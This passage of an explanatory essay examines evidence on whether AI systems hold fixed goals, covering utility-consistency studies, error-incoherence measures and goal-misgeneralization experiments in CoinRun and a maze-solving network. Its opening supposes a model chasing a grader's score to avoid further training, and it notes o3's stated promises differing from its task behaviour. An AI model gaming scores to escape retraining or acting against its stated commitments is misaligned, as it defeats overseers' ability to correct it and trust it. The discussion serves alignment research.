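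The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding further training, because both change their behaviour when the grader's preferences change. The score might therefore be the model's fixed final goal, but that goal might also be something else, or the model might have no fixed final goal.

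### Consistent preferences and inconsistent mistakes

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports tests of whether a single utility function fits the preferences that language models state across many scenarios. More capable models gave more consistent answers. The paper treats this as a sign that value systems emerge in these models without anyone designing them.

*Utility Engineering* found that models' preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable, which bears on whether a model has a single objective. But as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a utility function that fits those preferences may only describe the model's choices. A model's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to what it does when it has a task to finish, as o3's promises were. And the preferences may still be far from fully consistent. Richens and colleagues avoided assuming the usual axioms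 of rational choice in their theorem partly because, they say, current agents don't satisfy them. Preferences can become more consistent and still fall short of those axioms, so it is too early to treat these models as expected-utility maximisers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) looks at mistakes instead. If a capable system is pursuing the wrong goal, its mistakes should be consistent. If it is a "hot mess", they should be scattered. The paper uses a standard formula from statistics:

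error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is the system's "error-incoherence". Here is how it works for three delivery robots that should leave parcels exactly at a door:

| Where the robot leaves parcels | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
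| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 3 m too far | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 3 m too far or 3 m short, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 1 m or 5 m too far, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The paper connects this with AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 proposal that more intelligent things tend to behave less consistently and fit a single goal less well. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models got larger. On this view, failures of advanced AI would look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

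This seems to contradict *Utility Engineering*, but that study is about stated preferences and the other is about errors. A system could have consistent preferences and still act on them erratically. Measuring how consistent the errors are also doesn't identify a system's goal by itself. A delivery robot with the right goal will make the same mistake every time if two doors are swapped on its map, while one with the right address but a loose wheel will leave parcels in different places. Like the preference tests, this measure gives evidence about whether a system acts as though it has a single, unchanging objective, but it doesn't show what is inside the system.

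### Networks that kept their skill and lost their target

Small game-playing networks gave the first clear examples of a learned goal that differed from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the network still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

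In another test, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined a similar case, in which a network might learn to look for red things or for doors.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

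In this experiment, the agent stayed skilful while pursuing an unintended aim, which gives some support to the idea that skill and aim are separate. But "move right" may be more like a habit than a stored destination. Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from behaviour, by asking whether pursuing some reward explains a path better than following a fixed rule does. They state that their work doesn't show that the network searches for ways to reach a goal.

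The system's two parts behaved as if they had different wrong goals. An actor chose moves, and a critic estimated future reward to help train the actor. When the researchers let the player pass through the wall at the end of the level, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, as if the aim was to go right. The critic gave its highest value to the point just before the wall, where the coin used to be, as if the aim was to reach the wall.

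Researchers have since found part of a goal inside a maze-solving network that looks for cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 channels that track where the cheese is. By editing the activations in one of them, the researchers could send the network towards a square they chose without moving the cheese. They scored each edit by how likely the network then was to follow the path to that square. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

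This is much closer to changing the address in the delivery robot's register than anything in CoinRun. But moving the real cheese worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also represent the cheese's location in ways the 11 channels don't capture. The edits also changed only the network's representation of where the cheese was. Its tendency to go to cheese was in the rest of the network, and nobody had found where to edit it.
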